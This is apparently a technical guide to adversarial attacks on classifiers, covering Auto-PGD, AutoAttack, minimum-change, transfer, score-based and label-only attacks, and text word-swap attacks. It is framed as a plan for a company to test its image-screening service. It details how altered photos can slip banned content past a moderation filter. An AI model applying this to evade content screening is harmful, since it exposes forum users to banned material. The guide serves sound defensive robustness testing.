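Auto-PGD, which Croce and Hein introduced, adjusts the step size automatically, so the tester chooses only the number of steps. It begins with steps of 2ε, which can cross the whole allowed range in one move. In a run of 100 steps, it checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75 percent of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the step size was not halved at the last check and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, it returns to the best image so far. Each move combines three quarters of the new step with one quarter of the previous movement, which keeps the early, large steps from swinging back and forth.

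Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of ordinary PGD on 43 hardened models. With the usual loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models, but average robust accuracy was only slightly lower, at 54.00 percent compared with 54.84 percent for the most successful fixed setting. Changing the loss had a much larger effect, lowering Auto-PGD's average to 48.53 percent.

The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the true label. Software computes that probability from the model's raw scores, called logits, and a model can look robust merely because its logits are large. Suppose the logits for three categories are 300, 100 and 50, and the first is correct. The probabilities of the other two are so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds them to zero. The gradient is then exactly zero too, so PGD has no direction to follow. Dividing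 the logits by 100 gives 3, 1 and 0.5, which keeps the predicted label the same but lowers the probability of the correct category to about 82 percent and makes the gradient usable again.

The difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss avoids this:

DLR = −(z_y − z_other) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the logit of the true category, z_other is the highest logit among the rest, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest overall. In the example, the loss is −0.8 both before the division, −(300 − 100)/(300 − 50), and after it, −(3 − 1)/(3 − 0.5). The loss is negative while the model classifies the image correctly and becomes positive when the predicted label changes. On one CIFAR-10 model with 81.30 percent clean accuracy, robust accuracy under Auto-PGD was 79.67 percent with cross-entropy and 41.16 percent with a targeted form of DLR, which pushes the image towards a chosen wrong label.

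The DLR loss needs at least three categories, and its targeted form needs four, so neither works unmodified on a plain spam filter, which has only two. The image-screening service also needs its own loss, because it applies a separate threshold to each category. The tester could measure how far each banned category's score is above its threshold and lower the largest of these differences until it is negative. Every score would then be below its threshold, and the forum would publish the photo.

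### Finding the smallest successful change

FGSM and PGD look for a change that causes an error and is no larger than ε, a limit the tester sets in advance. Minimum-change attacks look for the smallest change that causes an error, so a single run over the test photos gives the whole curve of robust accuracy against ε.

The smallest change that flips the toy model's decision depends on how distance is measured. The score is 0.5, so an attacker who can move all three values by the same amount has to move each by just over 0.5/3.5, or 0.143. The smallest l2 distance is just over 0.5/√5.25, or 0.218, with most of the change in the first value, which has the largest weight. Under l0, the attacker needs to change only one value, lowering the first from 0.3 to just under 0.05.

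For a neural network no such formula exists, so the attack has to balance two aims. The Carlini and Wagner attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, puts them into one expression and minimises it:

‖δ‖ₚ + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max(z_other − z_target, 0)

The first term is the size of the change. The second is how far the score of the wrong label the attacker wants falls below the highest score among the other labels, and it is zero once the wanted label's score reaches that level. If the constant c is too small, the attack barely changes the original photo. If c is too large, the attack puts too much weight on causing the error and makes a bigger change than necessary. The attack therefore uses a binary search to find the smallest c that still works. It also writes each pixel value as ½(tanh(v) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, so any value of v gives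 a valid image.

This process is slow. The paper's comparison of different versions of the second term used 20 values of c for each image, with 10,000 steps for each value. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) found in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* that the best c for images of handwritten digits ranged from 1/2,048 to 32, so a tester can't use one value for every image.

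Their own attack, DDN, does not use c. It looks for the smallest ‖δ‖₂ that makes the model misclassify x + δ. It keeps the altered image at a set distance from the original and adjusts that distance after each gradient step, multiplying it by 1 − γ if the current image already causes an error and by 1 + γ if it doesn't. With γ = 0.05, a distance of 1 becomes 0.95 or 1.05. The distance therefore approaches the point where the label changes. On ImageNet, DDN took under ten minutes to attack 1,000 images, while the Carlini and Wagner attack took over 35 hours and found larger changes on average.

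The l0 distance is harder still, because a count of changed values has no useful gradient. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replaced the count with a smooth approximation and minimised

L(x + δ, y) + (1/d) · Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

where d is the number of input values and σ is 0.001. L is zero when the image causes an error and at least 1 otherwise. A change of 0.5 to one value adds 0.996 to the sum, nearly a full count, while a change of 0.01 adds 0.09. On its own this approximation tends to leave tiny changes everywhere, so after each step the attack resets to zero every change below a threshold. It raises the threshold while the image still causes an error and lowers it when it doesn't.

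Against four hardened CIFAR-10 models, the median number of changed values ranged from 11 to 32 out of 3,072. The median was 5 for an ordinary ImageNet model and 3 for one hardened against l∞ changes. The hardened ImageNet model is not necessarily weaker, because photos that a model already gets wrong count as zero, which lowers the median for less accurate models. But hardening gave it little protection against an attacker who changes a few values by a lot.

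*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, stopping each after 2,000 forward and backward passes. It scored each by how close it came to the smallest changes found by any of them. σ-zero came first for l0 and DDN for l2 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, although Auto-PGD tied with DDN on CIFAR-10. Versions of Auto-PGD led for l∞. None of the top-ranked attacks used a fixed step size. FGSM was among the five worst for l∞ on CIFAR-10, and the Carlini and Wagner attack, which had to fit its search for c into the same 2,000 passes, did not reach the top five for any distance.

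### AutoAttack's four parts

No attack in that comparison found the smallest change every time, which supports running several. AutoAttack, the standard combination, comes from Croce and Hein and counts a photo as misclassified if any of its four parts succeeds:

- **Auto-PGD with cross-entropy** runs once for 100 steps. It covers the ordinary case, and it was also the most effective part against most of the classifiers with a random element that they tested.
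- **Auto-PGD with targeted DLR** makes nine runs of 100 steps, each towards one of the nine likeliest wrong labels. It catches models whose large logits defeat cross-entropy, and photos for which an untargeted attack heads towards the wrong label.
- **FAB**, a gradient-based minimum-change attack, also tries nine target labels. It looks for the nearest point at which the label changes, so it can succeed where climbing the loss leads nowhere.
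- **Square Attack** sends up to 5,000 queries and uses only scores. It changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help, so it can catch a model whose gradients are useless.

The results for five CIFAR-10 models at ε of about 8/255 show why all four are included. The figures are accuracies in percent, and the letters stand for four other published defences.

| Model | Clean | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four |
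|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| A | 93.52 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
| B | 92.82 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 |
| C | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |
| D | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |

Testing model A with cross-entropy alone would have given a robust accuracy of 89 percent, although the classifier has no robustness. On model C, FAB never fooled the classifier, while Square Attack, which uses no gradients, did better than every other attack. On model B, robust accuracy is two points lower under the combined attacks than under the best single attack because the attacks succeeded on different photos.

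AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 models, by more than ten percentage points for 13 of them. For the remaining model, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and its developers had used PGD with 180 restarts. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, so testers can add attacks designed against a particular defence.

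Most of this test can't be run through the endpoint. Square Attack's 5,000 queries would take 83 minutes at one request per second, but 500 days at ten uploads a day.

### Where robust accuracy stands

RobustBench, a public leaderboard of hardened image classifiers, uses AutoAttack as its standard test. In the copy stored on 2 April 2026, the top CIFAR-10 entry at an l∞ budget of 8/255 has 93.68 percent clean accuracy and 73.71 percent robust accuracy. An ordinary classifier on the same list has 94.78 percent clean accuracy and 0 percent robust accuracy.

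Robust accuracy on the RobustBench list has risen slowly, from 44.04 percent for the model from Mądry and colleagues to 65.87 percent for the best entry from 2020 and 73.71 percent for the current leader, which dates from 2024. Much of the later improvement relied on more training data. The leader used 300 million synthetic images, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (July 2026) counted 98 hardened models on the list, the same number as in April, with none newer than 2024. His paper gives the highest robust accuracy as 75.28 percent, but RobustBench had already lowered that figure to 73.10 percent after a stronger attack.

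On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, Bunzel's 30 models average 46.69 percent robust accuracy and 73.12 percent clean accuracy. These figures are probably the better guide to what the company could expect from current methods, because ImageNet photos are closer in size to the images the screening service receives. However, the company's task has fewer categories.

### Adversarial training and its cost

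If the service fails its test, the main remedy is adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on an equal mix of ordinary and FGSM-altered images, and its error rate on FGSM attacks fell from 89.4 to 17.9 percent. Adding random noise of the same size to the training images hardly helped, with error rates of 86.2 and 90.4 percent for two kinds of noise. But models trained on one-step attacks such as FGSM later proved vulnerable to multi-step attacks.

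Mądry and colleagues put PGD inside the training loop instead. In symbols, training looks for the parameters θ that achieve

min over θ of the average of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the images that the attack produces. For each batch of photos, the software runs PGD against the current model, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered photos. With a ten-step attack, each adjustment takes about eleven times as much computing as usual. The method also needs larger networks, since the boundary between categories has to stay a certain distance from every training photo. The tests in the previous section showed that it protects poorly against kinds of change that training left out.

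Hardening also lowers accuracy on unaltered photos. The drop looks small in the RobustBench figures, where the top entry is only 1.1 points below the ordinary classifier on the list, but that entry is a much larger network trained on far more data. Bunzel compared hardened models with ordinary ones, and where he found an exact match in architecture, the hardened models were on average 7.92 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 13.96 points on CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 categories) and 8.52 points on ImageNet. Even the ten most robust CIFAR-10 models averaged 5.85 points below the best ordinary classifier of any design, which scored 99.50 percent, so they got more than twelve times as many unaltered photos wrong.

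Whether the loss of accuracy is acceptable depends on how common attacks are. If the forum receives 100,000 ordinary photos and 200 deliberately altered ones a month, losing 8.52 points would add about 8,500 wrong decisions a month to stop at most 200 attacks. That isn't worthwhile for mild nudity, but it might be for a much more harmful category if moderators can review the extra alarms. A task with only a few categories may also lose less accuracy, which the company can measure before it decides.

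Some developers recover part of the lost clean accuracy by combining a hardened classifier with an ordinary one. One such combination on RobustBench has 95.19 percent clean accuracy, 1.5 points above the top entry, and 69.71 percent robust accuracy, 4 points below it. Hardening could also weaken privacy. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) found in *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* that training faces were easier to reconstruct from face classifiers that relied on more robust features. After any retraining, the company has to run the attacks again because adversarial examples made for the old model are a poor test of the new one.

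### What a certified bound proves

Measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure, because further attacks can only lower it. A certified bound gives a lower limit by proving that no change within the budget can alter the label. For the toy model, the score can't fall below 0.5 − 3.5ε, so at ε = 0.1 it stays at or above 0.15 and the label is safe. For a neural network, software can calculate how far each layer's outputs could move and carry those ranges forward to the final scores. The ranges usually widen at every layer, so the proof may fail even for a safe photo, unless the developers trained the network to keep them narrow. One CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24 percent at 8/255 and a measured one of 32.64 percent, so the true figure lies between the two, but its clean accuracy is only 44.73 percent. Proofs work much better on handwritten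 digits, for which Croce and Hein cite a model with a proven robust accuracy of 93.32 percent at ε = 0.3 and a clean accuracy of 98.38 percent. Each proof covers only the stated distance measure and budget, so a certificate for l∞ changes of 8/255 would not cover a forum member who rotates the photo or puts a sticker over part of it.

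## Attacking the classifier through its endpoint alone

A forum member can't compute the screening model's gradients, so white-box attacks won't run on it directly. That leaves transfer, score-based and label-only attacks, which need different levels of access to the endpoint. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) implements 59 black-box attacks, 30 of which build the image without querying the target.

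| Attack | What the endpoint must return | Queries per photo | Who could run it at the image-screening service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Nothing before the finished image arrives | One | Any member |
| Score-based | Numerical scores for the categories under attack | Tens to thousands | The forum, or someone using its credentials |
| Label-only | The label, or just whether the photo appeared | Tens to thousands | Any member |

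### Building the image on a substitute model

A transfer attack needs a substitute, a model that does roughly the same job as the target and whose gradients the attacker can compute. The attacker might download a public classifier, train one on public photos, or train one on the endpoint's outputs (model extraction). The attacker then runs a white-box attack such as PGD on the substitute and sends the resulting adversarial example to the target.

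The toy model with the weights (2, −1, 0.5) shows why an error can carry over from a substitute to the target. At ε = 0.2, the gradient attack changed the input (0.3, 0.2, 0.2) to (0.1, 0.4, 0.0), and the score fell from 0.5 to −0.2. An attacker whose substitute has the weights (1, −3, 0.2) would build the same input, because the attack uses only the signs of the weights. If the substitute's second weight were positive, the attack would produce (0.1, 0.0, 0.0) instead, which the target would score at 0.2 and still label "banned". Networks that learned the same task from similar data often respond to similar patterns, so their gradients can have the same sign for enough input values that one image fools both.

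Zheng and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred better between models trained with the same strategy. They attribute this to the models relying on similar frequencies in the image, such as those that carry coarse shapes or fine texture.

An attack can also fit the substitute too closely, since the highest loss on one model may be a quirk of that model. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore looks for a broad region where the substitute's loss stays high, and where other models' loss is expected to be high too. At each of ten steps, its attack, AFA, samples 20 points around the current image and computes four gradients for each, or about 800 per photo. The attacker computes them all on their own machine, so the endpoint receives no queries until the end.

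The test of AFA used 1,000 photos, with Inception-v3, an older image classifier, as the substitute. The table shows the percentage of altered photos that each target misclassified under AFA and GI-MI, an earlier attack.

| Target | AFA | GI-MI |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4, a close relative of the substitute | 95.2 | 66.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 89.9 | 67.5 |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, which has a very different design | 56.7 | 20.4 |
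| Inception-ResNet-v2 after adversarial training | 50.9 | 9.8 |
| A classifier behind HGD, a filter meant to remove adversarial changes | 43.1 | 4.3 |

Transfer is much less reliable when the target has a different design or a defence. The budget was also generous, at 16/255. In one of the studies described earlier, people spotted changes of that size in 88 percent of altered faces. Still, a tester who tries only one substitute and one older attack could badly underestimate the risk. Trying several substitutes of different designs is better, perhaps along with an ensemble that averages their logits.

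### Following the scores

An attacker who sees scores can estimate the gradient by finite differences. For each input value i, the estimate is

∂L/∂xᵢ ≈ (L(x + h·eᵢ) − L(x)) / h

where L is the quantity the attacker wants to change, h is a small step and eᵢ is a change to value i alone. In the toy model, raising the first value from 0.30 to 0.31 raises the score from 0.50 to 0.52. The estimate is 0.02/0.01 = 2, which is the first weight.

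Repeating this for every value in a photo would take far too many queries, so practical attacks change all the values at once in n random directions u₁, …, uₙ and average the results:

gradient ≈ (1/n) · Σ [(L(x + h·uⱼ) − L(x)) / h] · uⱼ

For example, with h = 0.01, the direction (1, 1, 1) raises the toy score by 0.015 and gives the estimate (1.5, 1.5, 1.5). The direction (1, −1, 1) raises it by 0.035 and gives (3.5, −3.5, 3.5). Their average, (2.5, −1, 2.5), is a poor estimate of the true weights, but all three signs are right, and an l∞ attack uses only the signs. Two directions usually aren't enough, and attacking a real photo takes many more.

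*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) lists several attacks that estimate gradients. One of them, Bandits, saves queries by reusing information from earlier steps and by assuming that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients. These attacks all need a step large enough to change the returned score. If the endpoint rounds scores to whole percentages, most tiny steps will appear to have no effect.

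Square Attack doesn't estimate a gradient at all. Under an l∞ budget, it starts by adding random vertical stripes to the photo, moving each value up or down by the full ε. It then picks a square at a random position, chooses at random whether each colour channel inside it goes up or down by ε, and queries the endpoint. If the result is better than the best so far, it keeps the square, and otherwise it discards it. The squares are large at first and shrink as the search goes on. The attack judges each result by the margin

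Δ = score of the true label − highest score of any other label

and succeeds once another label overtakes the true one. For the image-screening service, the tester would replace Δ with the same threshold-based loss as in the white-box test.

Krone and colleagues ran Square Attack on 1,000 ImageNet photos at ε = 0.05, with a limit of 10,000 queries per photo. It fooled Inception-v3 on 99.6 percent of them, with a median of 31 queries and an average of 221. It fooled ViT-B/16 on 99.9 percent, with a median of 102 and an average of 204. The average for Inception-v3 is far above the median because a few photos are very hard. The hardest 5 percent took 2,779 queries on average and account for well over half of the queries in the successful attacks. The median is therefore the more relevant figure for a member who can choose among many photos, but a member who wants to publish a particular photo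 may be stuck with a hard one.

The researchers' own attack, RIBA, trains a small network during the attack to predict how the target's scores will respond, and uses that network to improve the altered image between queries. It needed a median of 66 queries on Inception-v3 and 79 on ViT-B/16. Its median was lower than Square Attack's only on ViT-B/16, a transformer, but on Inception-v3 it did better than Square Attack on the photos that were hardest for both attacks.

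RIBA can also send several candidate images in one request. On CIFAR-10, batches of 64 cut the average number of requests from 107 to 13 but raised the number of images to about 830. If an endpoint accepts batches, a limit on requests alone would leave most of those images uncounted.

Against a hardened CIFAR-10 classifier, RIBA succeeded on 18 of 100 photos, with a median of 414 queries. White-box PGD with up to 10,000 steps also succeeded on 18. Keeping the model's parameters secret therefore gave this classifier no measurable protection against an attacker who would otherwise have used PGD. Stronger white-box attacks than PGD exist, so this result does not show that scores are as useful to an attacker as gradients.

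### Searching with labels alone

Label-only attacks make up for the missing scores by measuring how far they can move in a given direction before the label changes. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Structure Estimation under Label-Only Oracles via Spectral Sensitivity*, write this distance as

g(v) = min{r > 0 : f(x + r·v) ≠ y}

where v is the direction, f gives the label and y is the true one. Each query shows whether a particular r is large enough. A binary search then narrows the range, and Liu and colleagues put the usual cost at about 20 queries for a precision of 0.001. The attacker now has a number to minimise even though the endpoint returned only labels. At the image-screening service, the "label" could simply be whether the photo appeared.

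HopSkipJump begins with an image that already gets past the classifier. A forum member might start with a harmless photo and use binary search to find the point between it and the banned photo where the forum starts hiding the mixture. The attack then submits a batch of copies of the mixture at that boundary, each with different random noise uⱼ added. Let φⱼ be +1 if copy j gets past the classifier and −1 if it doesn't. The average of φⱼ·uⱼ points roughly into the region that the classifier lets through. The attack takes a step in that direction, uses another binary search to move back towards the banned photo, and repeats. At the standard batch size of 100, one round takes more than 100 queries.

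RayS considers only directions in which every value moves up or down by the same amount. It starts by raising all of them, which makes the whole photo brighter. It then reverses the direction for half of the values and keeps the reversal if the boundary is now closer. After trying both halves, it moves on to quarters, eighths and smaller blocks.

The same idea works on the toy model. Suppose the search starts by lowering all three values of (0.3, 0.2, 0.2), with zero as the minimum. The label changes at a distance of 0.3, when all the values have reached zero. Raising the second value instead shortens the distance to about 0.143, so the search keeps that change. Also raising the third value would lengthen the distance to 0.2, and raising the first would prevent the label from changing at all, so the search rejects both. It ends with the first and third values going down and the second going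 up, which is the direction that the white-box attack computed from the weights. Liu and colleagues prove more generally that, under assumptions about how smoothly the loss changes, RayS approaches the gradient signs that FGSM uses.

ADBA follows the same sequence of blocks but avoids many of the binary searches. It reverses two neighbouring blocks separately to get two candidate directions, then tries both at the current best distance. If only one still causes an error, ADBA keeps that one, and if neither does, it keeps the old direction. If both do, it shortens the distance until one of them fails. A comparison therefore often takes only two queries.

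### Starting closer to the boundary

Liu and colleagues improved on ADBA mainly by choosing a better starting direction. Their attack, DPAttack, divides the photo into small blocks and measures how much each spatial frequency varies between them. It then generates random noise with the same mix of frequencies and uses the sign of each value as the starting direction. None of this requires a query. On ResNet-50, the decision boundary was on average 0.078 away along this direction, compared with 0.354 along ADBA's. The attack then reverses whole runs of neighbouring values that share a sign. An ImageNet photo has about 6,000 to 20,000 such runs, depending on the block size, compared with 150,528 individual values.

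The table shows success rates on an ordinary ResNet-50 at an l∞ budget of 0.05, measured on 200 ImageNet photos. The fixed version of DPAttack uses one block size for every photo. The adaptive version chooses a size for each photo, which takes about 15 queries.

| Query limit | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack, fixed | DPAttack, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.5% | 2.0% | 3.5% | 37.0% | 39.5% |
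| 50 | 6.0% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 51.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 15.0% | 25.0% | 49.5% | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 70.5% | 87.5% | 90.0% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 95.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 21.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

DPAttack's advantage is greatest when queries are scarce. At 100 queries, its lead is well outside the sampling error of about seven percentage points, but by 1,000 queries ADBA nearly matches it. Liu and colleagues tuned HopSkipJump's batch size so that it could work with fewer than 100 queries, and its success rate hardly changed between 500 and 5,000. The settings may not have suited longer runs, so these figures are weak evidence of how well HopSkipJump performs with a large query budget.

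ResNet-50 was also one of the easier targets. With 50 queries, the adaptive version succeeded on 55.0 percent of photos against ResNet-50, but on only 18.5 percent against each of three newer designs, ConvNeXt, SwinV2 and DeiT. Zheng and colleagues also found ConvNeXt and ViT-B/16 more resistant to query-based attacks than ResNet-50.

The median query counts in the paper include only successful attacks, so they understate how many queries an attack typically needs. ADBA's median at the 100-query limit is 59, but it succeeded on only 49.5 percent of the photos. An attacker with a randomly chosen photo would therefore need slightly more than 100 queries for an even chance of success.

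Adversarial training made a large difference to the attacks' success rates. On an adversarially trained ImageNet classifier with a limit of 1,000 queries, HopSkipJump succeeded on 10.5 percent of photos, RayS on 44.5 percent, ADBA on 45.0 percent and DPAttack on 50.5 percent (fixed) or 48.5 percent (adaptive). On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier, HopSkipJump succeeded on 4.5 percent, RayS on 20.5 percent, ADBA on 20.0 percent and DPAttack on 22.5 percent (fixed) or 21.0 percent (adaptive). With 200 photos, the differences between RayS, ADBA and DPAttack are too small to rank them reliably.

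The ImageNet test also allowed larger changes than the classifier's developers had trained it to resist, up to 0.05 rather than 8/255 (about 0.031). DPAttack succeeded on only 27 to 28 percent of photos with a limit of 0.03, and on about 87 percent with a limit of 0.10.

### What the commercial tests show

Liu and colleagues also attacked four commercial image-labelling services. The table gives success rates, with the median number of queries per successful attack in brackets.

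| Service | ADBA at 0.05 | DPAttack, fixed, at 0.05 | DPAttack, adaptive, at 0.05 | DPAttack, adaptive, at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud Vision | 53% (26) | 91% (22) | 100% (21) | 100% (15) |
| Imagga | 83% (61) | 90% (6) | 100% (23) | 100% (16) |
| Tencent | 33% (25) | 67% (10) | 75% (23) | 97% (17) |
| Baidu | 65% (25) | 88% (9) | 90% (21) | 99% (16) |

These results look alarming for the image-screening company, because a forum member could send 21 queries in just over two days. The adaptive version uses about 15 queries to choose a block size, so the label must often have changed almost as soon as the attack had its starting pattern.

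Neither the main text nor the appendix on experimental settings gives the number of photos sent to each service. The rates for the services are all whole numbers, while those from the 200-photo tests often end in .5. This suggests 100 photos per service, although rounding would look the same. With 100 photos, a success rate of 100 percent would still be compatible with a true failure rate of about 3 percent.

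The more serious uncertainty is what counted as an error. The paper's general rule is that the top label must differ from the true one. This rule is clear for an ImageNet classifier, because the true label and the prediction come from the same list of 1,000 categories. A commercial service has its own list, and Zhang and colleagues put Baidu's at over 100,000 categories. A photo of a beagle might reasonably get "beagle", "hound", "dog" or "pet" as its top label. Liu and colleagues don't explain how they matched such answers to ImageNet's labels, so some of the successes may be changes from one acceptable label to another.

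Screening is also a different task, because a new top label doesn't help the member unless every banned category falls below its threshold.

*STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much harder it can be to cause a specific error than any error at all. Its score-based attack draws thin coloured rectangles on the photo, covering roughly 2 percent of it in this test. The attack adds rectangles that lower the true label's score or raise a chosen wrong label's score, and later tries to replace them with better ones. The table shows success rates on 500 ImageNet photos with up to 10,000 queries each.

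| Classifier | Any wrong label | One randomly chosen wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 98.4% | 43.0% |
| VGG-16 | 100.0% | 80.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 95.2% | 70.8% |

On ResNet-50, the average number of queries rose from 796 to 7,544, with each failure counted as 10,000. The member's task probably lies between these two cases, since any harmless result will do but every banned score has to fall. ECLIPSE, the attack that had to turn cats into dogs, needed a median of 8,125 queries even with access to scores. The 21 queries reported for Google are therefore a poor estimate for the screening service, where an attack may take hundreds or thousands. An attack could still succeed quickly on photos that only just exceed the threshold, because Zheng and colleagues found that images close to the boundary take fewer queries.

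In their own test on Baidu's service, Zhang and colleagues sent 60 altered photos built on Inception-v3. They counted how often the top label was wrong and how often the true label dropped out of the top five. The second, stricter count is closer to what a forum member needs, because a gun label that slips to second place may still be above the threshold. AFA beat the other transfer attacks by at least five percentage points on both counts, but five points is only three of the 60 photos, so the ranking is uncertain.

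The transfer attack needed no search on Baidu's service, whereas DPAttack typically took about 20 queries. However, the transfer test allowed a larger change to the image (0.063 compared with 0.05). For the company, the two are best seen as stages of one attack, because a member can upload a transferred image first and start querying only if the forum hides it.

### A first test of the endpoint

A first test should measure what the screening service's own callers could achieve, judged by the success rule that matters to the forum. The procedure below uses 200 banned photos.

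1. **Make a staging copy.** The company runs a separate copy of the service with the same model version, preprocessing, thresholds and response format. This keeps the test traffic away from customers. If another company hosts the model and offers no such copy, the tester needs permission and should keep the request rate low. Liu and colleagues took that precaution with the commercial services, used registered accounts and paid the fees, but acknowledged that such tests may still break a provider's terms.
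2. **Check the starting point.** The tester sends each unaltered photo twice and keeps only those that the service flags both times. Otherwise, existing mistakes and unstable answers would count as successful attacks.
3. **Define success.** Every banned category must be below its threshold, and the photo must still show the banned content. The tester saves each successful image as an ordinary file, measures the change again and resends it. This matters because image files store whole steps from 0 to 255. A budget of 0.05 is 12.75 steps, so the file can use only 12.
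4. **Fix the query budgets.** A member gets 300 queries per photo, a month's uploads. A caller who sees scores gets 5,000. The tester counts every image in a batch as a query and includes refused requests in the total.
5. **Run the attacks from cheapest to dearest.** The table below gives a suitable order. If random noise of the permitted size already gets many photos through, the service has a basic reliability problem, and the later results say little about clever attacks.
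6. **Log everything.** For each query, the log should contain the time, photo, attack, random seed, size of the change, full response and any error code. A timeout or refusal is not a correct classification, and the log must keep them apart.

| Stage | Queries per photo | Most queries for 200 photos |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 1 | 200 |
| Transfer from three substitutes | 3 | 600 |
| Label-only, with DPAttack or ADBA | 300 | 60,000 |
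| Score-based, with Square Attack | 5,000 | 1,000,000 |

The full test takes at most about 1.06 million queries, which is roughly six hours at 50 queries per second but more than 12 days at one per second. This is another reason to use a staging copy. To save queries, the tester can drop a photo from later stages once an attack has succeeded on it, as long as the report gives only the combined result for each kind of caller. The first three stages give the result for members, and all four give the result for callers who see scores.

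The tester should plot the share of photos that got through against the number of queries, counting the failures in the denominator. The tester should also continue the label-only attack to 3,000 queries on a few of the photos still blocked after 300. If many of them then get through, the service is relying on the upload limit to stop those attacks, and a member with ten accounts could send 3,000 queries in a month.

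## Testing classifiers of text, software files, records and physical scenes

Nearly any small change to a photo's pixel values produces another valid photo, but changing one byte can stop a program from running, and changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Tests of text and software classifiers therefore need an explicit set of allowed changes and a check that each altered input still does what the attacker wanted.

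Many of these classifiers also receive only a list of measurements, called features, that software extracts from a web page, program or loan application. One such feature is the number of links on a web page. Researchers call the set of possible feature lists the feature space and the set of real objects the problem space. If φ(x) is the feature list of object x, an attacker working in the feature space looks for a list z with f(z) ≠ c(x). To carry out the attack in practice, the attacker needs a valid altered object x′ with φ(x′) = z, which may not exist.

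| Input | Allowed changes | Usual search | Check on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Different words or characters with the same meaning | Replace the most influential words first | People compare the two texts |
| Software file | Bytes that the program ignores, or equivalent code | Use gradients to choose bytes, then try values | Run both versions and compare them |
| Record | Fields the attacker controls, kept consistent with the rest | Gradient steps, then repair of broken rules | Build the real object and add up the cost |
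| Physical scene | A printed patch of fixed size and position | Optimise the average over many views | Print it and film it |

### Text that keeps its meaning

*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) lists four constraints that an altered text may have to meet: the same meaning, correct grammar, few changed characters and no sign of tampering. Which ones apply depends on the attacker. For example, someone trying to fool a plagiarism checker needs correct grammar, which a spammer can do without.

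Most attacks on text classifiers swap words. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) extends BeamAttack, a score-based attack that hides each word in turn and ranks the words by how far the true label's score falls. A language model trained to fill in blanks then suggests replacements for the highest-ranked word, and the attack can also delete the word or leave it alone. The attack keeps the few most promising versions of the text and moves on to the next word. Keeping two versions and trying six options for each takes about 12 queries per word. Once several versions fool the classifier, the attack returns the one that an automatic measure rates closest to the original.

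Fazla and colleagues tested this on five kinds of misinformation and three classifiers, and report a success rate of over 99 percent. People who compared a sample of the successful texts with the originals judged that only 7 percent had kept their meaning, 63 percent had changed it and 30 percent made no sense. This is probably because the language model suggests words that fit the sentence even if they change its meaning, such as "fell" in place of "rose".

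The human judgements come from a competition described by Przybyła, Wu and colleagues (2024) in *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6*. Judges compared 100 altered fact-checking texts from each of six teams, all of which had fooled an adversarially trained classifier. The table also gives each attack's success rate on the fact-checking task. Multiplying the two percentages estimates how often an attack both fooled the classifier and kept the text's meaning.

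| Team | Main change | Fooled the classifier | Of those, kept the meaning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFact | Words | 100% | 11% | 11% |
| TextTrojaners (BeamAttack) | Words | 100% | 7% | 7% |
| TurQUaz | Look-alike characters, split words | 100% | 62% | 62% |
| Palöri | Words | 100% | 14% | 14% |
| MMU_NLP | Look-alike characters, words | 68% | 96% | 65% |
| SINAI | Look-alike characters | 50% | 99% | 50% |

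OpenFact and TextTrojaners came first and second in the automatic ranking over all tasks, while MMU_NLP and SINAI came last. On the fact-checking task, the order is nearly reversed when only valid examples count. Fact-checking is unusually strict, because changing 1990 to 1991 makes a different claim. Word swaps would probably do better on film reviews. The two first-round judges also agreed only moderately. A service can convert many look-alike characters back to ordinary letters before classification, so testers should include any such step in the system they attack.

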